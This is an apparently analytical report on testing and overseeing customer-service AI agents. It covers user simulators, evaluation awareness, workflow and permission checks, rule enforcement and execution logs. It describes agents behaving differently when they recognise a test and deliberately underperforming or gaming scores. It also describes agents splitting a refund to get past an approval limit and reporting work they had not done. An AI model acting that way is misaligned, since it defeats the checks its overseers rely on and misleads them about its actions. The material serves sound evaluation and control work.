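2. A language model with the customer's profile reads the conversation up to that point and writes the next message.
3. A second language model sorts the real and the simulated message into one of five stages: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).
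4. The real stage is subtracted from the simulated one, and the differences are averaged for each conversation.

A positive result means the simulated customer is closer to buying than the real one was. Across 374 conversations, the mean result was +0.09 for customers who later bought and +0.40 for those who did not. Among non-buyers, resisting messages made up 25.1% of real messages but 13.5% of simulated ones, while considering messages made up 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. For example, where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price.

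Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient lowered the figure for non-buyers to +0.10 and the figure for buyers to −0.19. The gap between the groups hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. The instruction made both groups of simulated customers more reluctant by about the same amount, when only the non-buyers should have become more reluctant.

A company that used such a simulator to choose its sales agent would tend to pick one that pitches too often. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of the real customers' messages fell into the considering stage, compared with 75.2% of the simulated customers' messages.

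The study has limits that its title obscures. Every comparison is made at a point where the real customer wrote something, so the study measures reluctance in messages but not silence. The buyers were not reproduced perfectly either, since their share of "considering" messages also rose, from 33.7% to 46.6%. The data come from one company in an unusual business, and language models assigned all the stages without human checks. Chen repeated the analysis with a different model as simulator and another as judge, and the gap between buyers and non-buyers remained.

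Refund customers have a stronger reason to persist than people who receive a sales pitch, so the effect is probably smaller for the retailer, but it does not disappear. The customer with the broken kettle may give up if the agent asks for her order number a third time, and the retailer then has an unhappy customer and no refund on record. Chen points out that the simulated customer in τ-bench stops only when its instructions have been satisfied. It will therefore supply the number again, and the run can still pass.

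### Whether mock tools act like real systems

There is less evidence about mock tools. The most useful account is *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-support agents with a commercial simulator called Snowglobe. When the agent calls a mock tool, the component that plays the customer also writes the tool's answer. It does this without a database, using a partial description of the customer's situation and rules for keeping the answers consistent.

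This means the company doesn't have to build a copy of its systems. But a single component then supplies both the customer's story and the records the agent checks it against, so the two may contradict each other less often than at a real bank, unless someone plans the contradictions.

Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations do not test the real back-end systems, including delays, stored data and side effects. These can matter a great deal when an agent makes payments. Suppose the retailer's payment system refunds 60 euros for the kettle but takes so long to confirm it that the call times out. The agent may treat this as a failure and issue a second refund. A mock tool that always answers at once cannot reveal this fault. Developers can add delays and errors to a mock tool, but only those they have thought of, so a staging copy of the real software is a better test for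 such faults.

### Whether the grader is right

In the Carnegie Mellon study, people judged the same conversations that τ-bench's own program had graded. Of the runs that the program had failed, they considered 70.6% successful. Of the runs that it had passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

The program was not necessarily wrong about 70.6% of the failures, because a customer who got what she wanted may not know whether the company's policy allowed it. The customer who received two refunds of 175 euros would report complete success. Some tasks in this version of τ-bench also have known faults. The program's verdicts and the customers' opinions were only weakly related (a Cramér's V of 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1), so a company that wants its agent to follow policy and satisfy customers has to measure both.

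Language models are a poor substitute for the customers' opinions. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale, but it rated task success slightly lower than they did. Lowering all the model's ratings to correct for leniency would therefore move its task-success ratings further from people's.

### Whether the agent behaves the same when tested

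Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or behaves as if it recognised, that it is being tested. The term covers both the ability to distinguish a test from real use and the tendency to act on that distinction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the ability alone and measures only that.

Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether it probably comes from a benchmark or a live system. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Li and colleagues selected the questions separately for each model, because a question that works well with one model can be almost useless with another.

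The main result is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model had the highest AUROC, so models released since may well do better.

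The clues can be ordinary. One transcript contains a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet and a note that somebody will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified it as a test because of the note. GPT-5.4 classified it as real work, reasoning that real work also involves review.

Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction:

- A model may follow the rules more carefully because it is being tested, so it looks safer than it is.
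- It may break rules because nothing in a simulation has real consequences, so it looks less safe than it is.
- It may deliberately underperform, which hides what it can do.
- It may exploit its knowledge of how tests work to get a better score, which exaggerates what it can do.

For the retailer, the first case would be an agent that respects the 200-euro limit with invented customers but splits refunds with real ones. The second would split refunds only because the money is not real. The retailer does not know whether its pass rate is too high or too low, so it cannot correct the rate by subtracting a few points.

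Li and colleagues show that many models could distinguish tests from real use if something led them to do so, so a company cannot assume that an agent will behave the same way in both. However, the AUROC of 0.89 does not show that any of this happens in a refund simulation. The researchers asked the models directly, which gives something closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, and they assumed that the models answered honestly. Their transcripts include no customer-service benchmark, and much of the real use is programming. The politeness and full sentences of simulated customers could be a clue, but the study did not test this.

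### Nubank's agents in simulation and in use

Nubank's experience is the best case for simulation here, because the bank compared simulated results with real ones and then tried the selected agents on customers. The bank began with Card Delivery, an agent that answers questions about bank cards being delivered by post. Its successor, Card Management, handles a broader range of card requests.

Alcobaça and colleagues use simulation to screen candidate versions, not to approve them for general release. They first run the current version through a fixed simulation. For each candidate, they state in advance what should improve and what result would count as an improvement. They then run the candidate through the same simulation and apply the same graders to both versions. Candidates that meet the criterion go on to a live A/B test, and the team revises or reconsiders the others.

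The test of the simulator used four versions of Card Delivery that had already served customers. For each version, it compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones in four ways.

The first check compared conversation length, and the simulator matched real conversations poorly. Real customers wrote a median of 19 words per conversation, while simulated customers wrote 111. In 24.3% of the real conversations, the customer sent only one message. Simulated customers sent a median of six, and a quarter of their conversations ended at the limit of eight.

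They then converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content and measured the distance between the sets' averages. The simulated conversations were closer to the real ones than a set of off-topic conversations was. This is a weak test, since it mainly shows that the simulated customers were talking about the right subject.

For the third check, language models graded all the conversations on five criteria, such as whether the agent had failed to reissue a card. For comparison, Alcobaça and colleagues also built a simple simulator from two prompted language models. The average failure rates were as follows.

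| Card Delivery version | Real conversations | Snowglobe | Simple simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and the worst version but reversed the other two. Its correlation with the real results was 0.74, compared with −0.09 for the simple simulator. The 0.74, which Alcobaça and colleagues call a high correlation, is calculated from only four versions. If simulated and real results were unrelated, four points would still give a correlation at least this far from zero about 26% of the time.

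Snowglobe was no better than the simple simulator at estimating failure rates. Both were off by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Snowglobe's errors happened to preserve most of the versions' ranking, while the simple simulator made one very large error, on the version that was best in reality.

Seven experts tried to tell 50 real conversations from 50 simulated ones without seeing the tool calls. They correctly identified 42 of the real conversations and 35 of the simulated ones, so 15 simulated conversations passed as real.

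The team then used the procedure to develop Card Management. Its grader flagged unnecessary transfers to human staff in 22.4% of the simulated conversations with the first version. The rate rose to between 28.8% and 34.0% in the next three versions, then fell to 16.0% in the fifth. In a live A/B test against Card Delivery, the new agent raised the self-service rate, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person, by 4.9 percentage points. The bank measured customer satisfaction as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of detractors. This score rose by 36.69 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 32.81 to 40.57.

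That is a large gain, but it cannot all be attributed to simulation. Card Management also handled more kinds of request than Card Delivery, and customers may have been happier because the agent could do more for them. A fair test of simulation's contribution would have compared two Card Management agents, one developed with simulation and one without.

A second live test avoids this problem. The team ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 configurations of Card Management, using models that anyone can download and run. It chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, although the model failed to retrieve the right status information in 35.2% of the simulated conversations, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. The team reduced these failures by changing the instructions before the live test. In that test, the new configuration raised the self-service rate by 8.82 percentage points, with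 no significant change in satisfaction.

Here the agent's scope stayed the same, so the result is better evidence that screening can find a good candidate. But neither live test included a candidate that simulation had rejected, so we can't tell whether the rejected candidates would also have done worse in use. The live measures also provide little evidence about compliance, because a customer may be satisfied with a card she should not have received.

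Two of the paper's 16 authors work for Guardrails AI, the company that makes Snowglobe. This is a reason to want an independent replication, although the paper includes the unfavourable figures on length and the reversed ranking. It also reports that development sped up from 21.2 to 4.4 days per version, but those figures come from two different agents, and the team built the second with experience from the first.

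### Which uses of simulation survive

A company can use simulation to find faults in its agent, compare versions of it, or estimate how often it will fail. These uses depend on the five premises to different degrees.

Finding faults requires the least realism from a simulation. If the agent splits a refund in a simulated conversation, a developer can read the run and see that it broke the policy. The finding is useful even if the customer was unusually polite or the scenario is rare, as long as the situation could occur in reality and the verdict on the run is correct. At Nubank, simulation revealed failed tool calls and a configuration that lacked the software for reading tool calls, before either problem reached a customer. A run without faults is much weaker evidence of how the agent will behave in use, because the scenarios may leave out an important case and simulated customers rarely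 cause the misunderstandings that real ones do.

Comparing versions requires more, but errors that affect both versions equally cancel out. Suppose a simulation misstates the failure rate of version A by an amount e(A) and that of version B by e(B). Then

simulated difference = real difference + e(A) − e(B)

If a simulation's errors for two versions are equal, the comparison between them is exact, however large the errors are. If the errors differ, the ranking can still be right as long as the gap between the versions is large enough. At Nubank, version 1 actually failed 4.5 points more often than version 3. Snowglobe understated the failure rate by 7.7 points for version 1 and 2.5 points for version 3, and this 5.2-point difference was just enough to reverse their order. It ranked versions 2 and 4 correctly, which were 14 points apart.

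The simulator's errors are most likely to differ between versions when a change affects how customers react. Two versions that look up orders in different ways will probably be affected by the same bias. But if one version asks for three more details, simulated customers will supply them, while some real customers will leave. The simulator may also favour one of the agents. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made simulated users give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three sets of checks the paper examined detected the problem.

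A company can test whether its simulator ranks versions of an agent correctly. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Tallam proposes a similar check in Hindustan Times: across several pairs of versions, the one that does better in simulation should also do better in real conversations. At Nubank, Snowglobe's results met this test for five of the six pairs among four versions. A random ordering of four versions would do at least as well one time in six, so a company needs to compare more than four to be confident in the simulator's ranking.

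An estimate of a single version's failure rate depends on all five premises at once, and its errors can't cancel out as they can when two versions are compared. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they don't correct for a simulated customer who is too patient or a simulated payment system that never times out. If the retailer's new version passes 97% of its simulated cases and the old one passes 92%, the retailer has a reason to try the new version on a small share of its customers. It will have to count the failures among those customers to find out whether the rate is really 3%.

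## Inspecting an agent's execution logic before it runs

A simulation can only find faults in the situations it creates. A reader can find other faults without running the agent, by checking its instructions, workflow steps, rules and permissions, which together make up its execution logic. If the retailer's workflow has no step for staff to approve refunds above 200 euros, a reader can see that the step is missing, but a simulation will reveal this only if a simulated customer asks for a refund that large.

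### What the logic contains and what it leaves out

Execution logic covers everything that may or must happen, while an execution log records what did happen in one run. *Agents as Software* (2026) explains that a warning from a program that analyses an agent's configuration means that the configuration permits a bad run, not that one has occurred. Conversely, a year of logs without a split refund does not show that the logic prevents one.

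The execution logic also leaves out the model's own computation. A workflow diagram may contain a box labelled "decide whether the claim is plausible" without showing the calculations, involving billions of numbers, that the model performs at that step. A reader can see what text the model receives and which answers the software accepts, but cannot tell which answer a particular customer's message will produce.

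### From fixed workflows to free choice of tools

A reader can learn more from the logic when it leaves fewer decisions to the model. In a fixed workflow, code determines the order of the steps, and a model carries out only a few of them. For the broken kettle, the model might extract the order number and the complaint from the customer's message. Code then looks up the order, compares the amount with the limit, and either pays or forwards the case to staff. Because code makes the comparison, the model cannot skip it, even if it misreads the message.

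A written procedure leaves more decisions to the model. The retailer might write, "Look up the order, ask for a photograph if the item is damaged, refund up to 200 euros, and ask staff about anything larger." The model interprets these instructions again at every turn, and the software doesn't force it to get the photograph before issuing the refund. An agent with free choice of tools receives only a goal and a set of tools, and the model decides which to use and in what order.

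*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In the guide, Anthropic advises developers to try a single model call first, to use predefined workflows for known subtasks, and to let an agent choose its own actions when the task only becomes clear along the way. Anthropic's own research tool uses this last approach. A lead agent assigns searches to other agents, which work in parallel, and combines their findings. When users complained that the tool missed readily available information, the developers could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, the choice of sources or failing tools until they began recording production runs.

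Business products often combine these designs. ServiceNow, which sells software for service desks and other company workflows, offers individual agents and "agentic workflows". According to ServiceNow's *Test and validate* (2026), a customer should put an agent into use only after it has passed its test cases, access tests have confirmed who can use it, automated evaluations have met a set threshold, and someone has reviewed the content filter's logs and settings. ServiceNow claims its testing validates the agent's performance and security configuration. But the checklist relies mainly on test runs and does not include reading the workflow to check for a missing approval.

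### Reading the workflow

A program can do part of this inspection. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents software that extracts the workflow from agents built with four common toolkits and turns it into a graph of steps and arrows. In the paper's example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them, so the emails stop there without an error message. The program finds this fault by listing every step that has no outgoing arrow and is not an exit. It finds escalations that no case can reach by following all the arrows from the start and listing the exits it never reaches.

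A missing approval is harder to find because a workflow can contain an approval step and still have a path that bypasses it. Agentproof can check for such paths.

1. The developer marks the sensitive tools.
2. The program deletes every human step from the graph.
3. It follows all the remaining arrows from the start.
4. If it still reaches a sensitive tool, there is a path to that tool without human approval.

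Suppose the retailer adds a branch for items damaged in delivery that leads straight from the order lookup to payment. A program that only checks whether the workflow has an approval step anywhere will miss this path, but the procedure above will find it. For the procedure to work, the retailer would have to draw refunds above 200 euros as a separate step, because smaller refunds are supposed to reach payment without approval.

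Xavier and colleagues found structural defects in 5 of 18 workflows and no human step in 10 of the 18. The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included defects on purpose, so these counts don't show how common such faults are in companies. They also acknowledge that some of the ten may not need a human step. More usefully, the program found a missing review after an email draft in one workflow, although none of that workflow's ten randomly generated runs had taken the faulty path.

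The method depends on correct labels. In one toolkit, Agentproof identifies human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would mislabel "supervisor sign-off" as a model step. An approval step can also be in the right place but lack the information it needs. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a check that found this kind of fault in a software-repair workflow, where one step had to verify a repair without its full details. The retailer's workflow would have a similar fault if it asked staff to approve 175 euros without showing them that the agent had already refunded 175 euros on the same order.

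### Checking permissions against the task

A permission review compares what an agent can do with what its task requires. The refund agent needs to read orders, issue refunds, request approvals and write to customers. If a developer has given it a login from the customer-service team, it may also be able to change delivery addresses and delete accounts. Refunds require neither, so the reviewer should remove both permissions. *ActGov* (2026) narrows permissions further by limiting the agent to the tools needed for each task. An agent answering a question about a delivery date would have no access to the refund tool.

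Reviewers have to look at the combined effect of all permission settings. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that combines fixed safety checks, restrictions for the current run, company rules and the defaults of individual tools, then allows a tool call, denies it or asks a person. Its design keeps broad permissions from overriding restrictions on a particular task. Otherwise, a rule that allows all payment tools could cancel the limit on refunds. ServiceNow's access rules also interact across agents, workflows and tools, and the company recommends testing access as different users.

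A permission can also limit the size of an action. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents would escalate a refund request that was over the limit. When the refund tool itself had no limit, agents issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With a cap of $500 per call, no refund exceeded the cap, and the agents handled 48 of 60 trials correctly. In nine of the other twelve, they wrongly paid a partial refund that their permissions allowed but the customer had not agreed to.

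### Checking rules over tool calls by machine

Permissions define which calls an agent may make. Rules can add conditions based on the details of a call and what happened before it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for such rules, each of which has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a money transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member and, if so, asks the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a prescribed action or have the model re-examine its decision. Re-examination is the weakest option because it leaves the decision to the model.

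People can read the rules before release, and software applies them to each proposed call during the run. Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe executions in tests with agents that write and execute code. For agents controlling household robots, the rules reduced the share of hazardous tasks completed from as much as 79% in a category to zero, and the share of safe tasks completed from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results apply to dangers known in advance. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code but only 71% of the robot hazards.

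In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared AgentSpec with their own system, Agent-C, on customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Agent-C can also look up facts in the company's records, for example to check that a refund goes to the original payment method or a gift card. The table shows the share of non-adversarial tasks in which the agent followed the policy.

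| Model and method | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, instructions only | 37.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructions only | 93.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5, instructions only | 91.9% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 100% |

Software that blocks every call that breaks a rule will score 100% on compliance with that rule, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The results for instructions alone are more informative. Two leading models of 2025 broke a written airline policy in almost a third of tasks, although newer models may do better.

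The rules themselves can be faulty. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written policies into rules, then checked the rules mechanically. They had to repair or reject 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. One rule required authentication before any action, which blocked the two lookup tools the agent needed to authenticate the customer, so no conversation could have got past that point. After the checks, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks.

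A rule can also work as written and still block the wrong calls. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) compared the calls their rules blocked with the correct solutions to the tasks. A rule on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but a rule on baggage was right only 2 times out of 42. Inspecting a rule should therefore include testing it on cases with known answers.

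Inspection must also cover the data a rule uses. In *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer who paid for an order with a gift card asks for a refund to another card in her profile. A general check accepts the card because it belongs to her, while a rule that uses the order's payment history rejects it. Missing data can also cause a check to block valid requests. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) added checks that relied on a summary of the evidence in each run. In the runs Im traced, the summary left out details such as the order's status and the customer's authentication, so the checks rejected valid requests. Overall, the checks did not significantly reduce forbidden changes to the database.

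### Two rules for the split refund

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) includes a refund policy that software can check, with a maximum amount per transaction. The retailer's equivalent, in a form based on AgentSpec's, would be:

```
rule limit_per_call
trigger: issue_refund(order, amount)
check:   amount > 200
enforce: ask staff for approval
```

Both 175-euro refunds on order 114 pass this rule. To stop the second one, the retailer needs a rule on the total per order:

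```
rule limit_per_order
trigger: issue_refund(order, amount)
check:   refunded_so_far(order) + amount > 200
enforce: ask staff for approval
```

On the first call, the total is 0 + 175 = 175 euros, and the payment goes through. On the second, it is 175 + 175 = 350 euros, so the software pauses the run until a staff member decides.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in purchasing. Three $90 purchases in one day each respect a limit of $100 per purchase, but together they break a daily limit of $250. A more accurate check on individual purchases would not help, because it does not examine the daily total. The paper is conceptual and comes from employees of a supplier in this field, but its argument rests on arithmetic and does not need an experiment.

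The rule on the total works only if `refunded_so_far` is correct. If the software adds up only the refunds in the current run, it misses a refund split over two conversations, so the figure should come from the payment records. Two simultaneous calls could also both read a total of zero, so the software has to reserve each amount before it pays. *TraceGrant* (2026) uses a related idea, in which each action draws on a budget that the software tracks throughout the task. Kurady and colleagues also note that a total is wrong if the software cannot identify which actions belong together. For example, if the retailer's system splits one purchase into two order numbers, each order has its own 200-euro limit.

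Even if the software totals the payments correctly, it stops the agent only at the second one, when the customer already has 175 euros. To catch the split at the first call, the software would need the amount she had asked for, 350 euros. A model would probably have to extract that figure from the conversation and could get it wrong.

### Inspecting a plan for a single task

The logic discussed so far applies to every task. For an unusual or expensive task, the company can also ask the agent for a plan and check it before the agent acts. For order 114, the plan might be to look up the order, confirm the damage, refund the customer and tell her that the money is on its way. A person can review this plan but has to notice what is missing. A program can also check it. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called CaMeLoT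 that turns an agent's plan into states and transitions and checks it against rules about the order of events. If a rule required approval before any refund above 200 euros, such a check could reject the plan for order 114, as long as the plan stated the amount.

The agent may still depart from an approved plan, as it may from any other instruction, unless software enforces the plan. The agent also writes the plan before seeing any results. *Agents as Software* points out that during a run, tool results arrive one at a time, users clarify what they want and the environment changes. If the order lookup shows that the customer has already returned the coffee machine and received a refund, the agent should abandon the plan.

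A plan can also be too vague to rule out a violation. The step "refund the customer in line with policy" could mean requesting approval for a 350-euro refund or making two 175-euro payments without approval. The company can require a list of exact calls and have software block all others, but then the agent has to stop and submit a new plan whenever it finds something unexpected.

### Whether readable logic makes behaviour predictable

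A manager who has read every instruction, step and rule can predict what the agent will do only if the agent follows them. When code enforces a step, the agent will follow it unless the code has a bug. For example, if the payment software refuses any unapproved call that would bring an order's refunds above 200 euros, the manager can predict that refusal for every customer and every model.

Inspecting the logic before a run doesn't reliably show what an agent will do at steps that the model interprets. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the refund policy in its instructions and still tried to send a refund to a PayPal account that had not paid for the order. Reddy and colleagues ran each airline task five times with the same written policy. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of runs but completed only 8.0% of the tasks all five times. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for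 LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a requirement in ordinary language must be turned into a formal specification before anyone can verify it, and that something other than the agent should enforce that specification.

A coded step is also less predictable if its input comes from a model. In an example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer's software escalates every application with three or more material exceptions. One application starts with four, but before the software checks the count, other steps reconcile an address, remove an apparent duplicate and classify a discrepancy as immaterial. That leaves one exception, so nobody reviews the case. It is easy to predict that the software won't escalate an application with one exception, but not that the earlier steps will leave only one.

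Blocking a call also doesn't determine what the agent does next. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times. If the retailer's agent were refused a 350-euro refund, it might ask staff, give up or try two refunds of 175 euros. A careful reader could have noticed that "resolve in one contact" conflicts with a limit that requires waiting for staff, but could not have known from the text alone how the agent would resolve the conflict.

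### What more fixed steps cost

The retailer could make its agent more predictable by moving more decisions into code, but a customer whose request fits none of the coded paths would get no help or have to wait for staff. Yu and colleagues' banking rules allow payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. The rules blocked every payment to an attacker's account, but also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

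Rules can also help an agent complete more tasks. Reddy and colleagues' four airline rules raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. The rules helped because they blocked forbidden booking changes, which make a task fail, and an agent that is blocked can sometimes find a permitted solution. Added rules did not improve results on the retail tasks, where the tools already enforced many of the conditions.

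The retailer's rule on total refunds per order will also catch customers who aren't trying to get around the limit. If someone orders six lamps at 80 euros each and reports three of them broken in three separate weeks, the third refund request will go to staff because it brings the total to 240 euros.

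## What an execution log records

An execution log records the inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and approvals of a single agent run. The software around the agent writes the log during the run. The person responsible for the agent needs it to find out what the agent did for a particular customer.

Companies keep other records that people can mistake for an execution log. After the agent split the refund on order 114, the records would contain the following.

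| Record | Who or what writes it | Content about order 114 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution log | The software around the agent | Each model call and tool call, with inputs and results | Anything outside the logged software |
| Chat transcript | The chat software | The customer's request and the agent's replies | Both refund calls |
| Access log | The systems the agent connects to | Which account connected, and when | The request and the policy |
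| Business record | The payment system | Two payments of 175 euros | The conversation and the model's outputs |
| Agent's summary | The model | "Refunded 350 euros as requested" | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong |

The agent's own summary is the record most easily confused with an execution log. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket suggests configuring agents, or the platforms that coordinate them, to write a text file of their outputs at each stage of a task. This file is a simple execution log only if the platform writes it, because a file written by the model is another model output and can be wrong. The agents in the AutoBuddy tests, for example, sometimes reported work they had not done.

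### The log of the split refund

Logging software usually divides a run into spans. A span records one step, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end times, its input and output, and whether it ended in an error. Each span has its own identifier and that of its parent, the larger step it belongs to. The run itself is the outermost span. If a refund tool contacts a bank, that request becomes a span inside the refund call.

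A log for order 114 could look like this. Every entry also has the run's identifier, r-5821, and the status "ok".

| Entry | Parent | Start | Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10:14:02 | Run of refund agent, version 3.2 | "The coffee machine in order 114 arrived broken. I want my 350 euros back." | Closing message |
| 2 | 1 | 10:14:02 | Policy search | "refund, broken item" | Policy P-12: "Staff must approve refunds above 200 euros." |
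| 3 | 1 | 10:14:03 | Model call | Instructions, message, policy | Call: look up order 114 |
| 4 | 1 | 10:14:05 | Order lookup, account `refund-agent` | Order 114 | One coffee machine, 350 euros, no refunds |
| 5 | 1 | 10:14:06 | Model call | The above, plus the order | Call: refund 175 euros |
| 6 | 1 | 10:14:08 | Refund, account `refund-agent` | Order 114, 175 euros | Paid, payment 7741 |
| 7 | 1 | 10:14:09 | Model call | The above, plus payment 7741 | Call: refund 175 euros |
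| 8 | 1 | 10:14:11 | Refund, account `refund-agent` | Order 114, 175 euros | Paid, payment 7742 |
| 9 | 1 | 10:14:12 | Model call | The above, plus payment 7742 | "Your 350 euros are on their way." |

All nine entries have the status "ok" because no step failed technically. Someone who searches the log for errors will miss the split refund. To find it, they have to add up the amounts and notice that the run contains no approval.

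### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Logs from different suppliers are easier to compare if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes common names, including a set for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the run as a whole, while *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers steps such as searches and tool calls. The table compares these two documents with what an investigator would want to know about order 114.

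| Question | Where the answer is | OpenTelemetry's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the agent acted? | Entry 1, version 3.2 | Included when available |
| Which model responded? | An extra field in the model calls | Recommended |
| What did the customer want? | Input of entry 1 | Only if the company opts in |
| Which rule did the model receive? | Output of entry 2 | Only if the company opts in |
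| Which tool did the agent use? | Entries 6 and 8 | Recommended |
| Which order, and how much? | Inputs of entries 6 and 8 | Only if the company opts in |
| What did the payment system return? | Outputs of entries 6 and 8 | Only if the company opts in |
| Under which account did it act? | Entries 4, 6 and 8 | No field |
| Who approved the refund? | An approval entry, absent here | No field |

With the default settings, the log would contain two successful calls to the refund tool three seconds apart, but not the order number or the amounts. The retailer would have to turn on recording of those details and add its own fields for accounts and approvals. Even if it also opts in to recording search results, the conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. An investigator would know that the model received policy P-12, but would need a copy of the policy from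 that day to see what it required.

OpenTelemetry's conventions distinguish the model that the agent requested from the one that responded. In one example, a request for "gpt-4" gets a response from "gpt-4-0613". This distinction can help an investigator notice that a supplier has changed the model behind a name.

These names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article from the software company TrueFoundry (Wang, 2026), reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. Greptime (2026) lists the changes up to May. For example, version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.40 added a span for searches. Logging software built for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep using the old names until someone switches it to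 the new ones. Two agents in one company may therefore log the same thing under different names, and a search for the new name will miss entries that use the old one.

### Three kinds of record

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a logging system that divides the record of a run into three parts:

- operational records of the agent's own functions, with their start, duration and any errors;
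- cognitive records of exchanges with the model, including prompts, outputs and any reasoning or plan that the model writes down;
- contextual records of exchanges with outside systems, such as databases, files and web services.

For the second refund, the operational record would show that the refund function ran and finished without an error. The cognitive record would contain the model's stated reason for paying again, if it gave one, though that may not be the real cause. The contextual record would include the request to the payment system. A shared run identifier links the three records.

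AgentTrace creates the operational records by wrapping each selected function of the agent. The wrapper writes an entry, calls the function, and writes another entry when the function finishes or fails. Developers don't have to rewrite the agent, but the wrapper records only a summary of the function's inputs, so the figure of 175 euros may not appear. AlSayyad and colleagues say their system adds little overhead but report no measurements. Their paper is more useful as a list of what to record than as evidence that the system works in practice.

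### Provenance graphs

A log shows that the policy search came before the refunds, but not whether the policy influenced them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, describes how a provenance graph can represent such connections. The graph contains the run's steps and content, such as messages, documents and tool results, with labelled links between them. The survey defines nine types of link, but four are enough to show the idea.

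| Link | Meaning | Example from order 114 | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A step received this content | The model call in entry 5 received the policy | Software records it |
| Generate | A step produced this content | The refund in entry 6 produced payment 7741 | Software records it |
| Depend-on | The content shaped the step | "Resolve in one contact" may have led to the split | Test it, for example by repeating the run without the instruction |
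| Support | The content justifies a claim or action | The policy justifies asking staff, but not paying 350 euros without approval | A person or a model judges it |

More detailed logging cannot establish the last two links. The survey therefore advises a company that needs auditable agents to keep logging at the step level, and to spend its money on tools for replaying runs and on a fixed procedure for judging evidence. If the agent itself claims that the policy supports the refund, the graph can include that claim, but Wang and colleagues consider such self-reports the weakest source of links.

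They found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of links in a run, so there is little evidence of how accurate a full graph would be. The retailer can already use part of the idea by recording which version of the policy went into each model call.

### Whether the log is complete

A manager can conclude from a log that the agent made no other payments only if every payment would appear there. AgentTrace covers the agent's functions and common software libraries for web and database access. If the agent can start other programs, one of them could contact the payment system without using the logged functions. AlSayyad and colleagues describe another approach that records events in the operating system, where such requests are harder to miss, but these records reveal little about what the agent was trying to do.

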